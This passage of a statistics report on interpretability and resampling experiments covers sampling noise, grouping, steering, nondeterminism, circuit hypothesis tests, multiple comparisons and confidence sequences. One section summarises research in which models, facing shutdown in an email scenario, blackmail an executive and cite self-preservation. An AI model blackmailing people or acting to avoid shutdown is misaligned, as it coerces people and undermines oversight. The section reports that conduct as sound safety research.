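A difference between success rates can be too high or too low, so its errors tend to cancel in an average. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so sampling noise pushes it upwards. If a sentence has no effect and there are two common answers, two sets of 100 runs still have an average divergence of about 0.01. With five common answers, the average is about 0.04. Ten times as many runs would reduce both figures to a tenth. A researcher can measure the divergence due to noise alone by comparing two independent sets of runs from the same cut.

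*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the variation in answer rates along a text is noise. The study used two models with 8 billion parameters and 100 multiple-choice questions. At every token for one model and every sentence for the other, it sampled 200 continuations for each plausible next token. With only a few continuations, the answer rates varied erratically from one position to the next. With hundreds, they became smooth except for sharp changes at a few positions. The disagreement between independent sets of runs fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of runs, as expected from sampling noise.

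Bigelow and colleagues pooled runs from neighbouring positions, except across sharp changes, because most neighbours have similar answer rates. With 30 continuations at every token, pooling improved the estimates about as much as collecting seven times as many runs. However, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw data around the largest changes, which researchers most want to find. The 90% intervals from pooling contained the observed values only 48% to 64% of the time, and the team advises against using them.

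Testing with very few runs produces false discoveries. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, looked for "breakthroughs", points in a text after which the model succeeds at least 75% of the time. With four continuations, a point with a true success rate of 50% passes this test 31% of the time. Requiring six successes out of eight lowers the figure to 14%. Bulut doubled the runs for 148 ambiguous cases, and 55 of them still had between three and five successes out of eight.

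A second problem would have remained even with more runs. Each continuation had a limit of 1,024 tokens of reasoning, so success could rise late in a text simply because little work was left. Bulut therefore compared each continuation with a fresh attempt that had the same total number of tokens. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model still met the criteria for a breakthrough that depended on the earlier text.

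### Sentences in a blackmail scenario

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applies resampling to a scenario in which a model handling a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him, and their chains of thought sometimes mention self-preservation. The team took 20 texts that led to blackmail from each of four models and drew 100 continuations per sentence.

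A model can restate a removed idea a few sentences later, which would hide the idea's effect. Macar and colleagues therefore removed the idea each time it returned and counted the removals. Self-preservation sentences disappeared after about one to four removals, the fewest of any category, and outcomes with and without them diverged by only 0.001 to 0.003. That is less than the 0.01 expected from noise with two common outcomes, perhaps because most runs from the same position ended the same way. The effect is indistinguishable from zero. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a role. The finding also comes from a single scenario.

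They then tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other texts had effects near zero. Sentences the model itself produced at that point had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. This resembles the problem of unnatural activations, since a sentence the model would not have written may test how it handles an odd interruption. But the immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail texts, 67% of the model's own sentences and 65% of the handwritten ones shifted the plan in the next few lines.

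In a third experiment, sampling noise could have affected which prompts the researchers selected. They asked a model each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than ten percentage points. A hint with no effect would pass this test about 8% of the time if the answer's rate were near 50%, and about 1% of the time if it were near 10%, so some of the 40 may have qualified by chance.

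For each question, the researchers picked a text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then gave the model increasingly long portions of it without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer gradually more often as the portions got longer, which they interpret as a bias that builds up over many sentences. They measured these rates on new runs, so lucky selection did not inflate them. However, any text that ends in a given answer will tend to lead the model to that answer, so isolating the hint's influence would require comparing these texts with ones that reached the same answer without a hint.

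### Many runs on one prompt or a few runs on many

Running one prompt 1,000 times gives a precise effect for that prompt only. As with repeated replacement values, repeats do nothing about the variation between prompts. Suppose that an intervention lowers the success rate by 0.10 on average, but that its true effect has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts. With the same run-to-run variance as before, 0.49 for each pair of runs, a budget of 1,000 runs per condition gives:

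| Prompts | Runs per prompt and condition | Standard error if all runs count as independent | Correct standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.152 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.023 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.023 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

The third column barely changes, so a researcher who pools all the runs would not notice that the first design is almost seven times less precise than the last. With a single prompt, the researcher can't estimate the correct figure from the data, because they contain no information about other prompts.

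The correct standard error is again computed from one value per prompt, here the difference between conditions, and a bootstrap resamples whole prompts. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) has 16 answers to each of 30 benchmark problems, and resamples the 30 problems rather than the 480 answers. Some experiments need a different grouping. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) resamples whole episodes of an agent's activity, because the commands within an episode depend on one another. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) keeps all continuations of the same reasoning history together.

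Grouping can greatly change a standard error. In Miller's example of a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

In a study of how a model screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 chains of thought for each combination of résumé and candidate name. They continued each chain only once from every sentence, then averaged the results over sentences with similar meanings. This gives a good estimate of the effect of a type of sentence for a given résumé. The analysis covers only eight prompts, so it is much weaker evidence about résumés in general.

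Repeats are more useful when new prompts are hard to get. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separately measured the noise due to sampling different answers and the noise due to the choice of questions. When two models answered the same questions at ordinary temperatures, the noise due to sampling was usually larger. On a coding benchmark with 164 questions, the smallest difference Wang could typically detect was 11 percentage points when the two models were analyzed separately. It fell to between two and four points when Wang matched the models question by question and averaged several answers to each. Matching helps because a hard question is hard for both models, so its difficulty cancels out. The same should hold when comparing a model with and without an intervention, although Wang measured only benchmark scores.

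### Steering

*Steering* means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations to encourage some behaviour, such as agreeing with the user. Researchers often compute the vector from the difference between activations on examples with and without the behaviour. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven types produced the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely across individual samples and was often the opposite of what was intended.

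*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this variation, using 250 samples to build each vector and 500 to test it. Depending on the type of prompt, 29% to 43% of test samples moved in the opposite direction. On individual datasets, the share ranged from 3% to 50%. The average effect can therefore be positive even when many samples move the opposite way. If effects were normally distributed and 43% were negative, the standard deviation would be 5.7 times the mean, but 500 samples would still be enough to show that the mean is positive.

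The study measures the shift in logits, which involves no sampling, so the reversals are real differences between inputs and would persist if the runs were repeated. Real reversals are much harder to recognise in generated text. Suppose that steering raises the rate of a behaviour from 0.50 to 0.55 on every prompt, and that a researcher runs each prompt 20 times per condition. Sampling noise alone would make steering appear to lower the rate on nearly a third of the prompts. To report the share of prompts with reversed effects, a researcher needs either enough runs to distinguish each prompt's effect from zero or a statistical model that subtracts the sampling noise.

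### Differences at temperature zero

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, since it changes the quantity being measured. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable token, which seems to remove the need for repeats. An intervention that lowers the probability of a one-token answer from 0.90 to 0.51 then leaves the output unchanged, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the output if there is only one alternative.

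The output can also vary at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If each result is rounded to three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

Servers process several users' requests together in a *batch*. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the software chooses how to split its sums according to the size of the batch, so a request can get slightly different results depending on what else arrived at the same time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this explanation to Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Results can differ between batches even when the calculation is repeatable for a given batch. Fixing the random seed does not remove this variation,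 because the seed controls only the random draws.

The differences are small at first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied across otherwise identical runs of four models. With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the average standard deviation was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. With FP16, which has three more bits of precision, it was below 0.1. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation matters mostly for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and is negligible near 0 or 1.

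Such a small change can alter the chosen token only when the top two are almost tied, which is the case that *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes. Long texts are more likely to contain near ties. If they occur at one token in 1,000, a text of 4,000 tokens has a 98% chance of containing at least one. Everything after a changed token may differ.

The greater danger in an intervention experiment is a systematic difference between conditions. If a researcher runs the original model in large batches and the patched model one prompt at a time, part of the measured effect may come from numerical error. Using the same batch size and number format for both conditions reduces this risk. Researchers can check for the problem by patching a component with its own original activation, using the same code as in the real experiment. The effect should be zero, and any difference from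 zero measures the combined contribution of numerical error and the patching code. Repeated runs at temperature zero can also measure numerical error, but identical outputs from those runs don't count as independent confirmations of an effect.

### Repeating over independently trained networks

Every GPT-2 small result described earlier comes from one set of trained weights, which is fine for a claim about GPT-2 small. But a claim about an architecture or a training method covers all the networks it could produce. These networks differ because training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so the sample size for such a claim is the number of trained networks.

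Suppose a researcher trains five networks that differ only in their random seed and measures the effect of the same kind of head in each. The hypothetical effects are 1.0, 0.7, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, each with a standard error of 0.02 from a large set of prompts. The 95% interval for any one network is about ±0.04. The mean over the five is 0.84, but its standard error is 0.14, and with only five networks its 95% interval is 0.46 to 1.22, which more prompts would barely narrow.

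Heads at the same position can also do different things in different networks. Head 9.9 copies names in GPT-2 small, but after retraining, another head might do so instead. The researcher therefore has to identify the head by what it does, for example by choosing the one that copies names most strongly, and then measure its effect on new prompts.

Measurements across training seeds are easier to find for benchmark scores than for circuits. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed. On one question-answering benchmark, nq, significant differences were more common than chance alone would produce, while on another, hellaswag, they were rarer, so the importance of the seed depends on what is measured. Wang also warns that formulas for independently sampled answers do not apply to training seeds, because a seed affects all of a model's answers together.

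*AnchorCredit* (2026), which proposes a method for training models to produce structured output, separates the two kinds of repetition. It reports results for three training seeds, then gives confidence intervals for models trained with one of those seeds and notes that the intervals do not account for randomness in training. Even if a mechanism appeared in all three networks, a researcher could be 95% confident only that it appears in more than about 37% of networks trained the same way.

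## Testing circuits against random circuits

Even a precise faithfulness score is hard to judge without knowing what random circuits score, which isn't always zero. In *Query Circuits* (2025), random circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and ARC Challenge, so a score of 0.2 there would be no evidence that a search had done better than chance.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turns claims about circuits into hypothesis tests. In a hypothesis test, the researcher provisionally assumes a *null hypothesis* and calculates the *p-value*, the probability under that assumption of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis.

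The team tested six circuits. Two are the published circuits for the name task and Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Two come from toy transformers: an induction circuit, which continues repeated text (for example, predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs"), and a docstring circuit, which predicts the next argument name in Python documentation. The last two are the known circuits of two Tracr programs.

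### The strict tests

Three of the tests use an ideal circuit as the null hypothesis, so a circuit passes if the data don't contradict the ideal.

- *Equivalence*: the circuit should score higher than the full model on about half of the prompts. The team allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence*: with the circuit patched, the scores of the remaining network should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores. The team measured the relation, then shuffled the scores across prompts many times to see how strong it would look by chance.
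- *Minimality*: the circuit should have no unnecessary edges. To learn how little an unnecessary edge matters, the team added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges and recorded the change in score, for 1,000 to 10,000 such edges. An edge of the circuit fails if its removal matters more than that of an added edge in significantly fewer than 90% of comparisons.

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of prompts where the circuit beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
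|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr (both) | Pass by construction | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Inconsistent |
| Name task | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as minimal in their main results, but report in their appendix that fewer than half of its edges differ significantly from the added edges. A circuit fails the test if even one of its edges is unnecessary, so the appendix result implies that the docstring circuit is not minimal.

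A circuit can also pass a strict test because there is too little data. The induction dataset has only 40 text sequences, and the team did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. Failures are more informative, especially when their size is reported. Removing about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit left its faithfulness unchanged, as did removing about 20% of the edges in the name-task circuit.

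### The binomial test

The other two tests compare the candidate circuit with random circuits, and it passes only if there is evidence in its favour. For *sufficiency*, the candidate must be more faithful than random circuits. For *partial necessity*, patching the candidate must do more damage than patching a random circuit. The random circuits' scores form the *reference distribution*, which is used as the null distribution.

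The null hypothesis for sufficiency is that the candidate circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. Shi and colleagues also describe it in words as the candidate being less faithful than 90% of random circuits, but their formula is broader because it also includes a candidate that ranks in the middle.

Suppose that a researcher draws 30 random circuits and the candidate beats all of them. If its true winning rate were 90%, the probability of 30 wins would be

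0.9³⁰ = 0.042

This is below 0.05, so the candidate passes. If it loses once, the p-value is the probability of 29 or 30 wins:

0.9³⁰ + 30 × 0.9²⁹ × 0.1 = 0.042 + 0.141 = 0.184

The candidate now fails. With 28 random circuits or fewer, it cannot pass even with a perfect record, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052.

Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits, so a candidate must beat at least 96 of them to pass. A candidate that beats 95% of all possible random circuits would pass only 44% of the time. Drawing more random circuits would raise that figure and take little extra computation, since the team's software evaluates hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics processor. Using more prompts would make each faithfulness score more accurate but would not add comparisons.

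The 90% threshold is also easy to reach by luck and selection. Suppose a researcher draws 50 circuits at random, keeps the most faithful one and tests it against 100 new random circuits. It fails only if at least five of the new circuits beat it, which means the five most faithful of all 150 are new. The probability of this is (100/150) × (99/149) × (98/148) × (97/147) × (96/146), or about 0.13, so the chosen circuit passes 87% of the time. A threshold of 99% or higher would be a better test of a circuit found by an extensive search.

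### How the published circuits compared with random ones

The name-task and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits 30% the size of the full model.

Large candidates beat random circuits more easily than small ones do. A random circuit that contains the whole candidate should be about as faithful as the candidate itself, and this happens less often when the candidate is large. If each edge has a 90% chance of being included, a random circuit contains all of a 10-edge candidate 35% of the time, but all of a 100-edge candidate almost never. Shi and colleagues allow for this by comparing a candidate's winning rate with the probability that a random circuit contains it. The induction and docstring circuits had similar winning rates but different probabilities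 of being contained in a random circuit, and the team judged the induction circuit to be closer to the ideal.

All four circuits passed the partial necessity test against random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model. On the name task and Greater-Than, patching the entire model did less damage than patching the circuit alone, as in the experiment with the 26 name-task heads described earlier. This happened when the patch used activations from corrupted prompts, but not when it used zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

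### Choosing the random circuits

The test is too easy to pass if the random circuits match the proposed circuit only in size. *MechRL* (2026), for example, trains agents to search for circuits. As a control, it replaces the circuit with a random subgraph of the same size and treats the loss of faithfulness as evidence that the particular edges matter.

A random set of edges often contains no path from the input to the output. When every other edge is patched, such a set transmits nothing, so it scores the same as an empty circuit. Beating 100 of these sets amounts to beating the empty circuit once, but the binomial test would give a p-value of 0.00003. Shi and colleagues avoid this by building each random circuit from random walks that start at the input and end at the output, adding paths until the circuit reaches the required size.

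The random circuits match the candidate in size and connectivity, but not in layers or types of component. Some components, such as the first feed-forward block, matter for almost any prompt. If the candidate includes that block and most random circuits don't, the candidate may outperform them for that reason alone. A stricter control would use random circuits with the same number of attention heads and feed-forward blocks in each layer as the candidate, connected into complete paths.

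### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can beat every random circuit because the model needs it for every task. Li and Subramani (2026) tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by comparing circuits for addition, Boolean logic, the name task and three multiple-choice tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components (attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks) with the highest gradient-based scores. The task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They did this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP (which modifies the backward pass to improve the estimates), and repeated the analysis with single neurons as the components.

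Three measures summarise the results:

- *Reuse* is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- *Necessity* is the extra accuracy lost by patching the circuit instead of a random control set, as a fraction of the original accuracy.
- The *specificity gap* is the accuracy lost on a task by patching its own circuit, minus the average loss from patching the other five tasks' circuits.

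| | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, zeros | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Necessity, means | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap, zeros (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, means (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across prompts, but patching another task's circuit did almost as much damage as patching the task's own. The neuron circuits were much more specific to their tasks, but they covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. The name task was an exception, because patching its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

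The rows for means come from a repeat of the experiment in which Li and Subramani replaced activations with their average over the corrupted prompts instead of zeros. The pattern barely changed. With either scoring method, the accuracy losses under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and blocks. The low specificity therefore can't come only from the damage done by zeros.

However, the 0.56 for necessity is probably too favourable to the circuits. The control set is supposed to contain the same number of heads and feed-forward blocks as the circuit, all from outside it. But the EAP-IG circuit for addition in Llama-3.2-3B includes all 28 of the model's feed-forward blocks, so none are left for the control. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit includes 24 of the 26 blocks. An exact match is impossible in these cases, and a control with more heads and fewer blocks would be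 easier for the circuit to beat.

The same blocks help to explain the gap of 0.7 points. Removing nearly all feed-forward blocks would ruin most tasks, and accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the two losses would be similar even if the heads in the circuits were specialised. A better test is to patch only the components that belong to one task's circuit and not to another's. Li and Subramani did this with components selected on every prompt. Patching these components usually damaged other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the only exception. Patching its exclusive components removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

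Specificity also depends on the scoring method. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks for the same task had a Jaccard index of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from different papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

### Finding explanations in random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis, activity in some brain regions appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

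*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. The paper first tests a version of BERT, a language model, whose weights are random rather than trained, so it has learned nothing about sentiment. On 300 sentences from film reviews, many of the network's activation patterns still correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05. A *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than guessing.

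The proposed control is to run the whole analysis again on copies of the network with random weights. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If two of 100 random copies match the trained network, the p-value is 3/101, or 0.030. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator keeps the p-value above zero, since a finite number of copies can't justify a p-value of zero. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

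This control changed the conclusions of three probing experiments, each with 100 random copies:

- For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none could be distinguished from the random copies.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.
- For the locations of places in Pythia-160M, the random copies kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The trained layers improved on the random ones only slightly, though the difference was significant by the final layers.

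The other layers may still contain the information despite these results. Much of it is already in the words and survives random processing, so the difference between the trained and random networks is a better measure of what training added.

The experiments cover probes, so they do not show how often a circuit search would find a circuit in a random network. A random network can't do the name task, so its score hardly changes between the clean and corrupted prompts. Dividing by that small change would produce the extreme faithfulness ratios described earlier, so comparing the changes in score directly is safer.

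Less drastic controls test narrower claims. Randomising a single block shows whether a result depends on what that block learned. Using a partly trained version of the network shows whether the result was already present at that point in training. Shuffling the labels shows whether the method would find a pattern for any labels.

### Testing 144 heads at once

Testing every attention head in GPT-2 small raises the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon study. At the 5% level, about seven of the 144 heads would pass on average even if none had any effect. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 99.9%.

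The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 144 heads, each head needs a p-value of at most 0.05/144, or about 0.00035, which corresponds to an effect about 3.6 standard errors from zero. This keeps the probability of any false positive at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. Testing all 32,491 edges would require an effect of about 4.8 standard errors. When p-values come from random copies or random circuits, the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of draws, and reaching 0.00035 takes at least 2,879 draws per head.

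Controlling the *false discovery rate* is less strict. It allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the heads that the researcher reports. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05/144. The researcher finds the last rank that meets its limit and keeps every head up to that point. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented experiment in which all later ones exceed their limits:

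| Rank | p-value | Limit at this rank | Bonferroni | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00035 | Kept | Kept |
| 2 | 0.00020 | 0.00069 | Kept | Kept |
| 3 | 0.00110 | 0.00104 | – | Kept |
| 4 | 0.00120 | 0.00139 | – | Kept |
| 5 | 0.00300 | 0.00174 | – | – |

The third head's p-value is above its own limit, but the procedure still selects it because the fourth head's p-value is within its limit. The procedure suits a first screening, where a false positive leads only to an extra follow-up experiment. The Bonferroni correction is better when the conclusion depends on every selected head being a true positive. The standard guarantee for the false discovery rate assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a particular way, which may not hold for heads tested on the same prompts.

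In the minimality test, Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction across the circuit's edges. This makes it harder to show that any one edge is unnecessary, so a circuit with many edges passes more easily than it would without the correction.

Researchers should count every test they tried. Someone who tests a circuit with three replacement values, two scores and five sizes of random circuit has run 30 tests, even if the paper reports only one. Shi and colleagues warn that their tests could be misused in this way. Stopping as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05 causes a similar problem.

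### Why the largest effect is too large

Correcting the p-values leaves the estimated effects unchanged. Suppose again that no head has any effect, and that the 144 estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. Each estimate has a 2.3% chance of lying more than two standard errors above zero, so on average about 3.3 of the 144 will. About 0.9 will lie more than 2.5 standard errors above zero, and about 0.2 will lie more than three standard errors above.

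The largest estimate is therefore usually between two and three standard errors. The probability that all 144 estimates lie below z standard errors is Φ(z)¹⁴⁴, where Φ(z) is the probability that a single estimate does. This equals one half when z is 2.59, so the median of the largest estimate is 2.59 standard errors. Its mean is also about 2.6.

With ten prompts and the standard error of 0.23 from the start of this report, the top head would appear to have an effect of 0.6 logits even if its true effect were zero. With 1,000 prompts, it would appear to have an effect of 0.06. Real effects are also overestimated in top-ranked heads, because a head is more likely to reach the top of the ranking when its error is positive. Similarly, neuroscience researchers selected brain regions and measured their correlations on the same data, so they reported correlations that were far too high.

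Measuring the selected heads again on prompts that weren't used to select them removes this selection bias, because the errors on new prompts are unrelated to the selection and so average zero. Bootstrapping the original prompts doesn't remove the bias, because every resample reuses the data that put the heads at the top. If the replacement values are random, the researcher should also draw new ones, or any error the old values caused will carry over.

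Splitting 1,000 prompts into two halves raises the standard error of the final estimate from 0.023 to 0.033, but the researcher then has to correct for multiple comparisons only across the heads tested on the second half. For five heads, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01 instead of 0.00035.

Circuits should also be tested on prompts that were not used to select them. Li and Subramani selected components on 1,000 prompts and measured the damage on 200 others. New prompts do not help, however, if the score is the wrong one for choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several search methods 30 times per task, with 100 prompts for each run, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. A circuit with a higher faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on held-out prompts than another that the search had already found.

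### What a small p-value does not show

A tiny effect can have a small p-value. With 100,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.73, an average effect of 0.01 logits is more than four standard errors from zero and remains significant after Bonferroni correction for 144 heads. On the name task, this would be about 0.3% of the model's usual logit difference. Similarly, in the independence test for Greater-Than, both the p-value and the measured dependence round to 0.000, which is strong evidence of a relation that may be tiny. With enough prompts, almost every head will have an effect that differs significantly from zero, so it is more useful to test whether the effect is large enough to matter.

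A small p-value also doesn't show that a circuit is complete. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that produces its output when either of two components is active. A circuit with just one of them reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly and beats the empty circuit, but it leaves out half the mechanism. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two one-component circuits are the same size. Intervening on each component separately in the full network would show that both can produce the output.

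A circuit may beat 100 random ones and still be worse than circuits the sample missed. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched all 144 heads for the smallest set that carries the answer to the name task. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in random seed. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. GPT-2 small needed three heads, but in each of the other models exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. A random sample of 100 pairs would miss that pair 99% of the time.

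Finally, even the right set of components can have more than one explanation. In the small XOR network described earlier, Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms as explanations of the computation. Both matched the network perfectly under intervention, and each could be located in several groups of neurons. Rejecting the hypothesis that a match is due to chance would not help choose between the two algorithms.

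## Confidence intervals for a circuit in GPT-2 small

A test against random circuits shows whether a circuit's score is unusual but doesn't give the score a margin of error. Asiaee calculates one for name-task circuits with a method called Certified Interventional Fidelity. The score is the normalised recovery from denoising, clipped to the range 0 to 1. A circuit of 13 attention heads has an average recovery of 0.972. A researcher might want to claim that the true average is at least 0.95 and to stop testing as soon as the evidence is sufficient.

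### Why stopping early invalidates an ordinary interval

Ordinary confidence intervals require the researcher to fix the number of prompts in advance. The running average drifts by chance, so each extra check gives the researcher another opportunity to stop when the average is unusually favourable.

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* tabulates the overall chance of a false positive when researchers repeat a 5% test on accumulating data and there is no real effect:

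| Number of checks | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false positive | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

Ten tests on separate data would give 40%. The figure here is lower because each check reuses the earlier data. It still rises with more checks, and Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) note in *Always Valid Inference* that it reaches 100% if the researcher can continue indefinitely. More data brings the average closer to the true value, but the standard error shrinks too. The distance between the average and the true value, measured in standard errors, therefore keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds 1.96.

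*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulates the problem for surveys in which people choose between invented profiles, such as those of political candidates. The simulated choices did not depend on the profiles, so every true effect was zero. Testing after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500, produced a false positive in about 35% of simulations. A test designed for repeated checking did so in fewer than 5%.

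### The bound for a fixed number of prompts

Asiaee starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1. With n prompts and an allowed error probability of δ, the interval extends on either side of the average by

half-width = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

To get a half-width of ε, the researcher therefore needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 3.689 / 0.005, or 738 prompts.

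The formula doesn't contain the standard deviation, so it gives the same interval whether the scores are nearly identical or split between 0 and 1. Even if half of 738 scores were 0 and half were 1, the interval's half-width would be 0.05, compared with 0.036 for an ordinary interval.

### Intervals that are valid at every check

A *confidence sequence* gives a new interval after every prompt, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues prove in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) that this guarantee is equivalent to the final interval being valid no matter when or why the researcher stops.

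The simplest way to build one is to divide the 5% among all possible checks. Asiaee allows an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth prompt, because these amounts add up to δ over an unlimited number of prompts. The first check uses about 3 percentage points of the 5 available, the second uses 0.8, and the 2,000th uses less than a millionth of a point. Putting this tiny allowance into Hoeffding's formula in place of δ gives a much wider interval:

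| Method | Half-width at 2,000 prompts | Valid if the researcher checks and stops early? |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, fixed number of prompts | 0.030 | No |
| Hoeffding, error divided among all checks | 0.070 | Yes |
| Betting | about 0.005 | Yes |

An interval that allows early stopping need not be this wide. A formula from Howard and colleagues, adapted to scores between 0 and 1, gives 0.046 at 2,000 prompts. They also describe confidence sequences that stay within twice the width of an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. The 0.070 is therefore a weak baseline, which makes the betting method look somewhat better by comparison.

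### How betting takes advantage of low variance

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive narrower intervals from an imaginary game. For each possible value of the true average, a gambler bets that this value is wrong. Asiaee's version works as follows:

1. Choose a candidate average m, such as 0.90, and start with a capital of 1.
2. Before each prompt, choose a bet λ between −0.5 and 0.5, using only the earlier scores. A positive bet pays off if the next score is above m.
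3. Measure the score Y on the prompt and multiply the capital by 1 + λ(Y − m).
4. Rule out m if the capital reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for 95% confidence.
5. Do the same for every other candidate. The candidates that remain form the interval.

If m is the true average, gains and losses balance on average, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money. A gambler who starts this fair game with 1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the chance were higher, stopping at 20 would be a profitable strategy. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts, so the researcher can check after every prompt.

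If m is wrong, a sensible bet makes the capital grow. How fast it grows depends on how much the scores vary, because a loss does more damage than an equal gain repairs. For example, gaining 50% and then losing 50% leaves only 75% of the original capital. Suppose that two circuits both have an average recovery of 0.97. One scores 0.97 on every prompt, while the other scores 1 on 97% of prompts and 0 on the rest. With the best constant bet within the limits, ruling out a lower average takes about this many prompts:

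| Candidate average | Every score is 0.97 | Scores are 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 88 | 102 |
| 0.95 | 302 | 613 |
| 0.96 | 601 | 2,108 |

Hoeffding's formula would give both circuits the same interval. The gambler can bet the maximum on the steady circuit. On the variable one, the best bet against 0.96 is only 0.26, because with a larger bet an occasional zero would lose the gambler too much money. Researchers don't know the best bet in advance, so Asiaee adjusts it after each score based on which bets would have worked so far.

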